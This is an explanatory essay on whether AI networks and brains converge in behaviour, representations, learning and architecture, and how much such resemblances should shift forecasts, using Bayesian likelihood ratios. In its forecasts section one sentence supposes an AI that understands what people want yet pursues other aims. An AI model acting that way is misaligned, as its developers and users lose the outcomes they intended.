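# How much convergence between AI architectures and brains should update forecasts

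## What does it mean for AI systems and brains to converge?

Two systems converge when they independently reach similar solutions. The idea comes from biology, where birds and bats both fly although their last common ancestor did not. Neuroscientists and AI researchers now apply it to the brain and to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. Some of them report that the two encode pictures and sentences in similar ways, or learn from similar error signals, even though brains evolved and engineers built the networks. If they are right, the resemblance may help predict where AI is heading. How much it helps depends largely on what exactly is similar and whether the engineers had the brain in mind when they designed the networks.

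### Networks and brains

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers of simple units, called neurons after the cells that inspired them. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the layer below by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they hold what the network has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image network, in which the first layers may detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer is the network's representation of that input. Neuroscientists use "representation" in the same way for the pattern of firing in a brain area.

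A language model's weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them automatically. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson, 2024) compares this to tuning the dials on a really big machine. The program gives the model a passage without its last word, compares the model's prediction with the true word, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the true word more likely. It repeats this for trillions of examples.

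Backpropagation determines which way to adjust each of the model's several hundred billion weights. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much the error would change if each weight changed a little. If E is the error and w a weight, this is the derivative ∂E/∂w, and training replaces w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the weights, whereas changing the weights one by one and measuring the error each time would take hundreds of billions of trials per adjustment.

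Most leading AI models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises these vectors layer by layer. Lee and Trott, in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, describe two steps in each layer. The attention step moves information between words. For every word, the network computes a query, which describes the kind of word that would help interpret it, and a key, which describes the word itself. The network multiplies queries with keys to score each pairing, and moves information between words whose pairing scores high. In "John wants his bank to cash the", the query for "his" might match the key for "John", so the vector for "his" picks up information about John. A feed-forward step then processes each word separately. The largest version of GPT-3,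 OpenAI's 2020 language model, performs both steps 96 times before it predicts the next word.

Three parts of the brain often come up in comparisons with AI. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles much of perception, language and planning. The hippocampus, which lies beneath the cortex, stores memories of particular events and places. It contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in one particular spot. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) assigns these cells to memory. The dopamine system is a small population of midbrain cells that release dopamine widely, much of it into the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help to select actions. On the usual account, laid out in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, short bursts of dopamine reflect the difference between the reward an animal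 predicted and the reward it got, and the brain uses that difference to improve its predictions.

A popular scheme assigns a different kind of learning to each of three brain regions. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* describes a version in which the cortex learns regularities without a teacher, the basal ganglia learn from reward, and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, corrects movements that miss their target. The scheme is useful but probably too simple. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats and found that it also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no reward value.

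### Four levels of likeness

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying any information-processing system: the problem it solves, the steps and representations it uses, and its physical machinery. A slightly different division is more useful for comparing AI with brains, because the procedure a trained network carries out differs from the procedure that trained it. This division has four levels: behaviour, representations, learning algorithm and architecture (which parts there are and how they connect).

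The Turing test assesses convergence at the level of behaviour. A judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave judges five minutes with both at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. But judges may be fooled because they miss real differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected written responses to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding from people and from the later GPT-5. Human judges shown two responses were only slightly better than chance at identifying which came from a person. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as punctuation and typing errors, told the two sources apart with about 92% accuracy.

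*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) gives an example of convergence in representations. Chen and Bonner took 19 networks of very different designs, all trained to classify photographs, and broke their internal activity down into 149,743 dimensions. For each dimension, they measured how well it could be predicted from the other networks' activity and from brain scans of eight people looking at the same pictures. Most dimensions were peculiar to one network and had no counterpart in the brain. A small set appeared in many networks, and these also matched the brain scans best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its measured similarity to the brain, so the convergence is real but limited to a small part of what the networks represent.

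The best-known match between learning algorithms in AI and the brain involves temporal difference learning, an AI method in which a program adjusts its prediction of future reward when the next moment's prediction is higher or lower. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how neuroscientists discovered that dopamine cells fire in patterns that closely resemble the algorithm's error term.

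The convolutional network, an architecture for processing images, passes a picture through a series of layers much as the brain passes it through a series of visual areas. Sejnowski notes in *Are brains and AI converging?* that the hierarchy of areas in the visual cortex inspired the design. Whether the transformer resembles anything in the brain is disputed. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that it does not, because attention multiplies one set of activity by another, an awkward operation for real neurons, whereas an ordinary network layer multiplies activity by stored weights. Sejnowski raises the possibility that the loop between cortex and basal ganglia does a similar job to attention, but at the level of wiring the sceptical view is stronger for now.

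### Why one likeness does not guarantee another

Systems that produce identical output can work very differently inside, so a machine that talks like a person may not think like one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, comparing two networks that each draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors bred images over many generations, and the other learned the finished picture by standard training. Because these networks produce only one image, Kumar and colleagues could display what every neuron contributed. The bred network had tidy, reusable parts. In the trained one, the information behind a single feature was scattered over disconnected pieces, which were tangled up with pieces of other features. Large language models may be disorganized in the same way, but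 this comparison cannot establish whether they are.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that, in a simple class of networks, different hidden representations can produce the same output. These networks have two sets of weights and no nonlinear function. The first set, W₁, turns an input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns h into the output W₂W₁x. Multiplying all the weights into one hidden neuron by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten changes the representation but leaves the output exactly the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ turns the hidden representation into Qh without changing the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

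This matters for measurement because researchers often compare a network with a brain by asking which inputs evoke similar patterns in each. If the columns of H are the hidden patterns for all inputs, the table of similarities is HᵀH. Multiplying the hidden patterns by Q changes the table to HᵀQᵀQH, which is generally different unless Q only rotates or reflects. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden patterns for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without reducing the network's accuracy on the task. Two networks can also have the same representation but compute different functions, if they share W₁ and differ in W₂.

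The proof shows that networks can represent the same task differently, but Braun and colleagues also found that this freedom largely disappears if the network must keep its weights small or keep working when noise disturbs them. The task then fixes the table of similarities. Whittington and Dorrell build on this point. Spikes and strong connections use energy, so brains face a similar pressure. Whittington and Dorrell think this helps explain why trained networks so often match recorded neurons when in principle they need not. Similar behaviour is therefore some reason to look for similar representations, but researchers still have to check for them directly.

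For other pairs of levels too, a match at one does not guarantee a match at the other. Chen and Bonner trained 20 copies of a single architecture on the same images for the same task, varying only the random starting weights, and most dimensions still differed from copy to copy. Yet in their set of 19 networks, architectures with little in common shared the brain-like dimensions. Brain-like representations also don't imply brain-like learning. Whittington and Dorrell list matches between networks and single neurons in visual, auditory and prefrontal cortex, but they regard exact backpropagation as implausible in a brain, where a connection seems to have only local information to learn from. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model of the brain should have to pass separate tests of behaviour and representations. To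 pass the test of representations, the model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another.

### Convergence and copying

The model case of convergence is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto a light-sensitive retina. Vertebrates have camera eyes, and so do cephalopods such as squid and octopuses. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan et al., 2025) notes that the last common ancestor of the two lineages had no image-forming eye. In a squid, light falls directly on the photoreceptors, while in a vertebrate the retina is back to front, so light must first cross several layers of cells. If the squid eye were a copy of the vertebrate eye, it would have the backward retina as well as the lens. The two lineages share the features that optics requires for forming an image, and they differ where optics allows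 more than one design.

Even so, the two eyes are only partly independent, because they evolved separately but from some inherited parts. Gavriouchkina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that more than 60% of the gene transcripts active in the octopus eye have counterparts active in vertebrate eyes. Their own comparison suggests that the common ancestor may already have had two types of photoreceptor and two populations of nerve cells for seeing. The same complication arises with the brains of birds and mammals, which biologists also often describe as convergent.

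*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial and biological systems arrive at similar strategies because they face similar problems in processing information, and compares this to the evolution of the camera eye. The trouble with the analogy is that squid and vertebrates evolved their eyes independently, whereas AI researchers have studied brains from the start. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) traces the weighted sum inside every artificial neuron to a 1943 model of real nerve cells. The Transmitter lists other ideas borrowed from brains, including convolution and dropout, a training technique that silences random units, much as synapses sometimes fail.

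The examples at the four levels differ widely in how well they meet this standard. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test is close to plain imitation, since the model learned from text that people wrote and was told to act human. Convolution was deliberately copied from the brain. Temporal difference learning falls in between. Psychologists' experiments on learning informed the algorithm, but it wasn't based on recordings of dopamine cells, so its later match with those cells was a discovery. The image dimensions that Chen and Bonner found are the best candidate for convergence, because they appear in networks whose designs owe little to the visual cortex and that no one had fitted to brain data. But people took the photographs and chose the categories, so what the networks learned about the visual world was not entirely independent of people.

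### Three forecasts

A resemblance between an AI system and the brain should change a forecast only to the extent that the resemblance would be less likely if the forecast were wrong, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. Features that engineers copied from brains tend to be weak evidence because they would be about as likely to appear either way.

- **How soon AI becomes general**, able to do nearly any intellectual work that people do: if brain-like representations are a "necessary stepping stone" to higher capability, as Shen and colleagues suggest, then their appearance in today's models could mean that less of the road remains.
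- **What concepts AI will use**: if the structure of the world pushes every capable learner towards the same categories, future systems may divide things up much as people do, even where no one has taught them to.
- **How hard AI alignment will be**, that is, making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend: a system that shares human concepts might be easier to instruct and to inspect, although it could understand perfectly well what people want and still pursue something else.

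## When does a resemblance count as evidence?

Most arguments from convergence to a forecast rest on the hypothesis that the problems brains and AI systems face have few good solutions, so systems that become good at solving them end up alike. If this is true, today's resemblances should persist and new ones should appear as AI improves. Otherwise, the resemblances have some other cause, and future AI systems may look nothing like brains.

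Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a resemblance should change belief in the hypothesis. The rule uses odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% is odds of 1, and a belief of 75% is odds of 3. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds are the odds before considering the resemblance and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If H is the hypothesis and R the resemblance, the likelihood ratio is P(R | H) / P(R | not H), the probability of seeing R if H is true divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false.

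If a resemblance would be 90% likely with shared constraints and 30% likely without them (the numbers are only illustrative), its likelihood ratio is 3. But if engineers copied the feature from a neuroscience textbook, they might well have done so whether or not the problem demanded it. The two probabilities could then be more like 95% and 90%, which would lower the ratio to about 1.06. The resemblance would be just as close, but it would hardly be a reason to believe in shared constraints.

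Other things besides copying also make a resemblance more likely without shared constraints. An AI system may have learned a human-like trait from data that people produced. The description of the trait may be so loose that almost any system fits it. Or researchers may have compared many traits and written up only the ones that matched.

### What AI took from neuroscience

Researchers disagree about how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, say that the contribution of ideas from neuroscience to AI's progress is often overlooked. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

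The convolutional network is the best-known example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. In 1959 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described simple cells in the visual cortex, each of which responds to light in one small region of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima drew on their recordings for his 1980 neocognitron, the forerunner of convolutional networks, but Gershman points out that he also departed from them. In a convolutional layer, one small filter slides over the whole image, so all the units that use it are shifted copies of one another. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded, however, differed in shape, and the regions they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. The departure turned out to be very useful, because a 5 × 5 filter has only 25 weights to learn however large the image is, whereas separate filters at 10,000 positions would need 250,000.

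Gershman finds even less borrowing in temporal difference learning. Its inventors, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, published accounts of animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, using largely the same experimental data, but only the 1990 account contained the algorithm. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. Instead, Sutton and Barto spent the intervening years working out what problem a reward-learning machine has to solve.

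If Hassabis and colleagues are right about how much AI owes to neuroscience, many resemblances are partly copies and should get likelihood ratios close to 1. Gershman's history makes the AI side more independent, so the later match between temporal difference learning and dopamine cells counts for more. But it also makes the neuroscience less independent. Gershman lists theories of the brain that came from other fields, such as models of efficient coding that grew out of information theory. A neuroscientist who already has an engineer's algorithm in mind may look for it in the recordings and overlook other descriptions that fit equally well. This is a milder problem than copying, because no theory can change how dopamine cells fire, and the recordings could have failed to match. Gershman considers such a match a pretty good clue that an algorithm is on the right track, at least for building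 human-like intelligence.

Engineers also borrowed theories of the brain, which can be wrong. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the 1943 model neuron behind today's networks is "complete rubbish" as a picture of real nervous systems. If a network later matches the brain in a respect that the borrowed theory got wrong, copying can't explain the match.

A single network can have some features borrowed from the brain and others that it learned in training. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a deep network to identify objects in pictures, and only then compared it with the brain. Its activity matched the brain's visual circuits better than any earlier model had. In *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain*, Collins quotes Daniel Bear, a member of Yamins's group, who says that the match is "not entirely a coincidence, because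 one directly inspired the other", but still remarkably good. Engineers had borrowed the layered design, but the later layers learned what to respond to in training. Researchers can separate the effects of design and training by testing an untrained network with the same design, because training cannot explain anything that the untrained network also matches. Gershman cites work in which recent models of visual cortex did only slightly better than an untrained one. To that extent, the match is evidence about the design that engineers borrowed from the brain.

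Experience replay is harder to classify. A program that uses it stores past experiences and learns from them again later. Brains do something similar when they run through a sequence of memories in a fraction of a second. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) presented replay as a way to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. DeepMind (2019) describes the AI work as a parallel discovery, but adds that the two fields' studies of replay have since developed together. The original idea may therefore be a case of convergence, while later versions owe something to neuroscience.

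The transformer has a similarly mixed record. Ohmae and Ohmae (2026), in *Brain-AI convergence*, argue that transformers and the neocortex "independently converged" on similar principles, but they also write that the transformer's designers worked with reference to attention in the neocortex. Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski (2024), in *Transformers and Cortical Waves*, describe the link between the two kinds of attention as loose. If they are right, engineers copied little more than the word "attention", so the convergence could still be independent, but the shared word is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

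### Learning from the same people

A language model trained on human writing will reproduce many human habits whether or not its internal workings resemble a brain's. If it groups whales with fish in some contexts and with mammals in others, it may have learned the grouping from people's sentences. If so, its agreement with people is only weak evidence that it works like a brain.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained some versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 20 years of neuroscience papers, and others on the same papers with every character in reverse order. Reversed text is very unlike anything people learn from. The researchers then tested the models on BrainBench, where the task is to pick which of two versions of a recent abstract reports the real results. The backward models did as well as the forward ones. Patterns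 that survive reversal were evidently enough for the test, so a good score on it is poor evidence that a model processes text as people do.

Comparing models with brain scans only partly avoids this problem. A scan of someone reading a sentence partly reflects the sentence, and so does the activity of a model given the same sentence. Cleaner evidence would come from systems trained on data that no person had written, selected or labelled.

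### Loose categories and selective searches

Neuroscientists' methods can find brain-like features in things that are nothing like brains. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied these methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers know every connection among its roughly 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some transistors were essential to one game but not to another, which in a brain would look like specialisation. Others seemed tuned to particular conditions, as sensory neurons are. But the "Donkey Kong" transistors did generic jobs that one program used and another did not.

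If an old games chip also appears to have specialised units, finding them in a neural network is weak evidence that the network has converged with the brain. To make a stronger case, researchers would have to specify a feature of the specialisation that the network and the brain share but the chip lacks.

When categories are loose, the same fact can also count for either side. Ohmae and Ohmae count the transformer's uniformity as a parallel with the brain because they regard the neocortex as a fairly uniform circuit that handles many tasks. Seol, who regards the cortex as a mosaic of differently built areas, counts it as a structural error. They also disagree about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only some of them for any given word. Ohmae and Ohmae compare this to the brain's switching between expert regions, but Seol objects that the sub-networks all have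 the same structure, unlike areas of cortex. Both descriptions of the models are accurate. The dispute is about how much two systems must share before both count as modular, and unless researchers settle that before comparing them, a match on "modularity" has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Comparing many features and reporting only the matches has a similar effect, even when each category is precise. Suppose researchers compare 20 features, each with an independent one in four chance of matching by accident. They should expect five accidental matches, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. A paper that reports only the five matches will look persuasive, although the researchers would have found about as many without any shared constraints.

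A search that starts from AI is biased in this way. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, urges neuroscientists to investigate which principles of generative AI also operate in the brain. That is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but it misses features of the brain that have no counterpart in AI. Ohmae and Ohmae do report mismatches. For instance, a transformer takes in a text all at once and passes it forward through its layers, whereas the neocortex receives its input bit by bit and has connections that loop back. They suggest that such differences may not be fundamental, because transformers with a recurrent design now perform comparably. They may be right, but if we count every match and treat every mismatch as inessential, we can only conclude that AI resembles the brain.

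The best protection is to commit to a prediction before looking. Ohmae and Ohmae partly do this by saying that their view would be weaker if the brain used fundamentally separate circuits for predicting, understanding and producing language. Before testing for it, researchers predicted the match between dopamine cells and distributional reinforcement learning, an AI method that predicts the whole range of possible rewards instead of their average.

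### Testing one analogy

A transformer writes one word at a time. The program adds each word to the end of the input and runs the network again. Sejnowski calls this the outer loop and finds it "reminiscent of the loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia". That brain loop helps brains learn and produce sequences of movements and, he suggests, of thoughts.

The brain's loop works differently in detail. Nearly all areas of the cortex send signals to the basal ganglia, but the basal ganglia send none directly back (*Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm*, 2014). Instead, they steadily inhibit parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. When they pause the inhibition, the thalamus passes signals on to the cortex. At least five of these loops operate in parallel. The model in Arakawa's *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* (2024) is based on the hypothesis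 that the cortex predicts an action and the basal ganglia, having learned from rewards, determine whether it goes ahead.

In both loops, the result of one step affects the next. But the transformer's loop returns the chosen word along with all the words before it, while the basal ganglia open or close a route through the thalamus. Sejnowski sees the transformer's growing input as a similarity to the brain, whereas The Transmitter treats it as a difference, on the grounds that the network has no working memory and makes up for this by rereading an ever longer text.

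It is hard to think of an observation that would have counted against the comparison in this form. Any program that uses its earlier output to continue a sequence has an outer loop. The older recurrent translation networks that Muller and colleagues describe also fed each word back in. A toy program that picks each word from a table of which words usually follow the previous one does the same, and nobody would call it a case of convergence with the brain. The brain was also likely to have a suitable loop, since the cortex has loops with the cerebellum too.

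Sejnowski's other suggestion, that the basal ganglia do the work of attention, is a separate claim, because attention operates inside every layer, while the outer loop runs once per word. It also has many rivals:

- Muller and colleagues, Sejnowski among them, propose that waves of activity travelling across the cortex do a similar job by holding the recent past in a spatial pattern. They mention the basal ganglia and the cerebellum as further possibilities.
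- Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, show how circuits connecting the cortex and thalamus could compute attention.
- *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023) derives an approximation to attention from a network of neurons and astrocytes, a type of brain cell that is not a neuron. The derivation requires a particular choice of parameters.
- Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, and proposes adding a separate module modelled on the basal ganglia.

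Several of these proposals could be true together. The mathematical ones show that a circuit of the right kind could compute attention, but not that the brain does so. With this many candidate sites, someone would probably have found a counterpart to attention however the brain worked.

An experiment could disprove a more specific version of Sejnowski's second claim. For example, if the basal ganglia perform the function of attention, disrupting them should impair an animal's ability to select the relevant item from memory more than its ability to remember the items.

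Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, ran this more demanding kind of test on AI models. In some models of the brain, circuits linking the frontal cortex and basal ganglia contain an input gate, which controls what enters working memory and where it is stored, and an output gate, which controls what the brain reads out. Traylor and colleagues trained small transformers on a task adapted from research on these gates. The network received a series of symbols, each assigned to one of two memory registers, and had to output whether each symbol matched the one already in its register. An instruction to store or ignore the new symbol then determined whether it replaced the old one.

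In a network that had mastered the task, attention's keys acted as the input gate and its queries as the output gate. When the researchers changed one instruction from "store" to "ignore" and inserted only the resulting keys into an otherwise unaltered run, the network's attention moved away from that symbol every time. They then trained 20 more networks from different random starting points. Five solved the task perfectly, and three of those soon passed both gating tests in full. The other 15 got between 94% and 99.99% of answers right, but many failed the gating tests, with scores as low as 49%.

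This result deserves more weight than the likeness between the loops because the networks could have failed, and many did. It is still modest evidence, because the task was meant to require gating, which leaves few other ways to solve it perfectly, and because Traylor and colleagues compared the networks with models of the brain instead of with brain recordings. A ratio of 1.3 seems generous for Sejnowski's original analogy.

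### From a resemblance to a forecast

A high ratio for shared constraints can still change a forecast only slightly. Suppose a forecaster thinks the shared-constraints hypothesis is 50% likely to be true. She thinks general AI by some date is 60% likely if the hypothesis is true and 40% likely if it is false. Her forecast is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%. A resemblance with a ratio of 3 raises her odds on shared constraints from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises her probability from 50% to 75%. Her new forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios, again with illustrative numbers.

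| Likelihood ratio | Belief in shared constraints | Forecast of general AI by the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 57% | 51% |
| 3 | 75% | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | 58% |

Even certainty about shared constraints would raise the forecast only to 60%. The change in the forecast equals the change in belief in the hypothesis multiplied by the gap between the two conditional forecasts, which is 20 percentage points here. If the gap were 60 points, with general AI 80% likely under the hypothesis and 20% likely otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 3 would move the forecast from 50% to 65%. A large update therefore requires a wide gap as well as a striking resemblance.

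The resemblance could also lower the forecast. Someone might think that if general AI must share the brain's solutions, and current systems still lack many of them, general AI is further off. With the 60% and 40% swapped, the same ratio of 3 lowers the forecast from 50% to 45%. The calculation also assumes that the resemblance affects the forecast only through belief in shared constraints. Direct evidence of what AI systems can do may outweigh the resemblance altogether.

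Advocates of convergence usually have several resemblances to offer, and it is tempting to multiply the ratios. Ohmae and Ohmae list four: learning from prediction errors, using one system to predict, understand and generate, attention at every level of a hierarchy, and quick adaptation to new tasks. Four ratios of 3 multiply to 81, which would take a 50% belief to 99%. But multiplying them like this is valid only if the resemblances are independent of one another, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In general, the ratio for two resemblances together is

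P(R₁ | H) / P(R₁ | not H) × P(R₂ | R₁, H) / P(R₂ | R₁, not H),

so the second resemblance counts only to the extent that it is still informative once the first is known.

By Ohmae and Ohmae's own account, the four are closely related. A model that has learned to predict the next word can generate text almost automatically, by outputting its predictions one after another. They attribute its quick adaptation to new tasks to the same prediction learning, combined with attention and large scale. Suppose that, once the first resemblance is known, the second is 95% likely with shared constraints and 90% likely without them. Its ratio is then 1.06 instead of 3. The two together have a ratio of about 3.2 instead of 9, and belief in shared constraints rises to 76% instead of 90%. Resemblances found in unrelated systems, with different training data and different methods of comparison, come closer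 to being independent evidence.

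## Do AI models and brains represent images and concepts alike?

Networks trained on pictures group them partly as human brains do, and better networks tend to match brain scans more closely. How close the match looks depends heavily on the measure. In 2026 several teams showed that common measures had exaggerated how alike networks are. After their corrections, networks still match in which things they represent as similar, but much less in how similar.

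The best-known early match, from Yamins and colleagues' 2014 experiment, concerned only object recognition. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader convergence. As networks grow and learn from more data, they suggested, their representations converge on a common model of the world, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the objects people perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

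*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the main test, in which Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models. One proposed explanation is that the more varied a network's tasks are, the fewer representations can serve all of them. This is a version of the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. If this explanation is right, brains should share those representations too, since they deal with the same world.

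### Measuring similarity

A layer of a network may have 4,096 units. An fMRI scan, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, divides a brain region into small cubes called voxels. Nobody knows in advance which unit should correspond to which voxel, so researchers show both systems the same pictures and compare their responses indirectly.

A brain score measures how well the network's activity predicts the brain's. Researchers fit a linear map on some of the pictures and test it on the rest. If X holds the network's activity and Y the brain's, they choose the weights W that minimise

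‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term keeps the weights small so that the map does not simply memorise noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity on the pictures left out of the fitting.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitting. Researchers subtract every unit's average activity and compare the two systems' tables of similarities between pictures. If K and L are the two tables,

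CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of pictures. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a cruder measure. For each picture, researchers list the k most similar pictures in each system, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all pictures. It depends only on which pictures make each list, not on their exact distances.

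The measures can disagree completely. Suppose two systems each have a single unit, which responds to six pictures as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| System B | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In both systems, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the car's is the truck and the apple's is the pear, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is a perfect 1. But System A puts the vehicles between the animals and the fruit, while System B puts the animals in the middle. Because each system has only one unit, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two rows, which is only 0.26. According to *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, most studies of convergence have nevertheless relied on a single measure, with a handful of models and one dataset.

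### Do better models match the brain better?

Shen and colleagues compared 630 models with fMRI scans of four people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. The 594 vision models received the photographs, and the 36 language models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion weights, received a human-written caption for each photograph. The researchers divided the cortex into 180 regions and computed CKA between each region and each model, using the layer three quarters of the way through the model. A model's overall score was its average over the 5% of regions that it matched best.

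Models that performed better tended to have higher brain-model similarity. For language models, the correlation between similarity and a composite score from six benchmarks was 0.89. For vision models, the correlation with accuracy at classifying photographs was 0.53, so differences in accuracy account for about 28% of the variation in similarity.

The figure for language models is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the 36 models belong to a few families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so there are far fewer than 36 independent cases. Larger models also tend to be better at everything, and the relationship is much weaker, though still present, after controlling for size. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a summary by Shen, Zhao and colleagues for a 2026 conference, reports that the correlations then fall to 0.54 and 0.31. Performance therefore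 accounts for 29% and 10% of the variation that size leaves unexplained.

Vision models mostly matched visual areas, and language models matched areas involved in meaning and memory. The people in the scanner were looking at pictures, so the language-model match is little evidence of how brains process language, which other researchers have studied in the brain's language areas. Shen and colleagues add this caveat in the 2026 version and attribute the match to the meaning of the scenes. It is still remarkable that a language model given only a caption produces activity resembling that of a person who sees the scene. The resemblance is less surprising given that the caption's writer had also seen the scene and chose to mention what people tend to notice.

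Shen and colleagues also followed similarity during training. In the Pythia family of language models, it levelled off after about 10% of training, when scores on two benchmarks had reached only half their final values. In a family of vision models, it reached 85% of its maximum after 20% of training. These results were the basis for the 2025 preprint's "stepping stone" claim. In the 2026 abstract, Shen and colleagues call brain-like representations only "a robust early-emerging correlate of learning". They also add Granger tests, which check whether including one quantity's past values improves a prediction of another quantity based on its own past. Past similarity helped predict performance in nine cases out of ten, and past performance helped predict similarity in three out of ten.

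The softer wording is right because a Granger test cannot exclude a common cause, and improvement in next-word prediction is an obvious candidate. A language model's ability to predict the next word improves fastest at the start of training, long before the model can answer benchmark questions, so anything that depends on this ability will seem to rise before benchmark scores do. To show that brain-like representations are necessary, researchers would have to prevent a model from forming them and see whether its performance suffered. Until someone does, early similarity is only weak evidence that general AI is close.

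### What makes a vision model brain-like

Existing models differ in size, training and data, so a correlation across hundreds of them cannot show which of these makes a model resemble the brain. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) varied these factors separately by training versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They computed brain scores from fMRI scans of eight people and also used magnetic recordings of four people's brain activity to compare timing.

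Training raised DINOv3's brain score, averaged over voxels, from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Seven other vision models also scored higher after training. The untrained DINOv3 network thus reached about a third of the final score, a smaller share than in the work Gershman cites, where trained models of visual cortex barely beat an untrained one.

Size mattered less, with an increase of about 50-fold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights, raising the score from 0.096 to 0.107. EPFL's notice *New preprint* (2025) summarises a study of vision models in which larger scale kept improving the match to behaviour, but the match to neural activity levelled off. However, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models with higher performance are more similar to one another and to human fMRI. These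 results are compatible if similarity rises quickly at first and then flattens. Shen and colleagues' data also fit a logarithmic curve slightly better than a straight line. If the curve has flattened, a future vision model could be far more capable than today's without being noticeably more brain-like.

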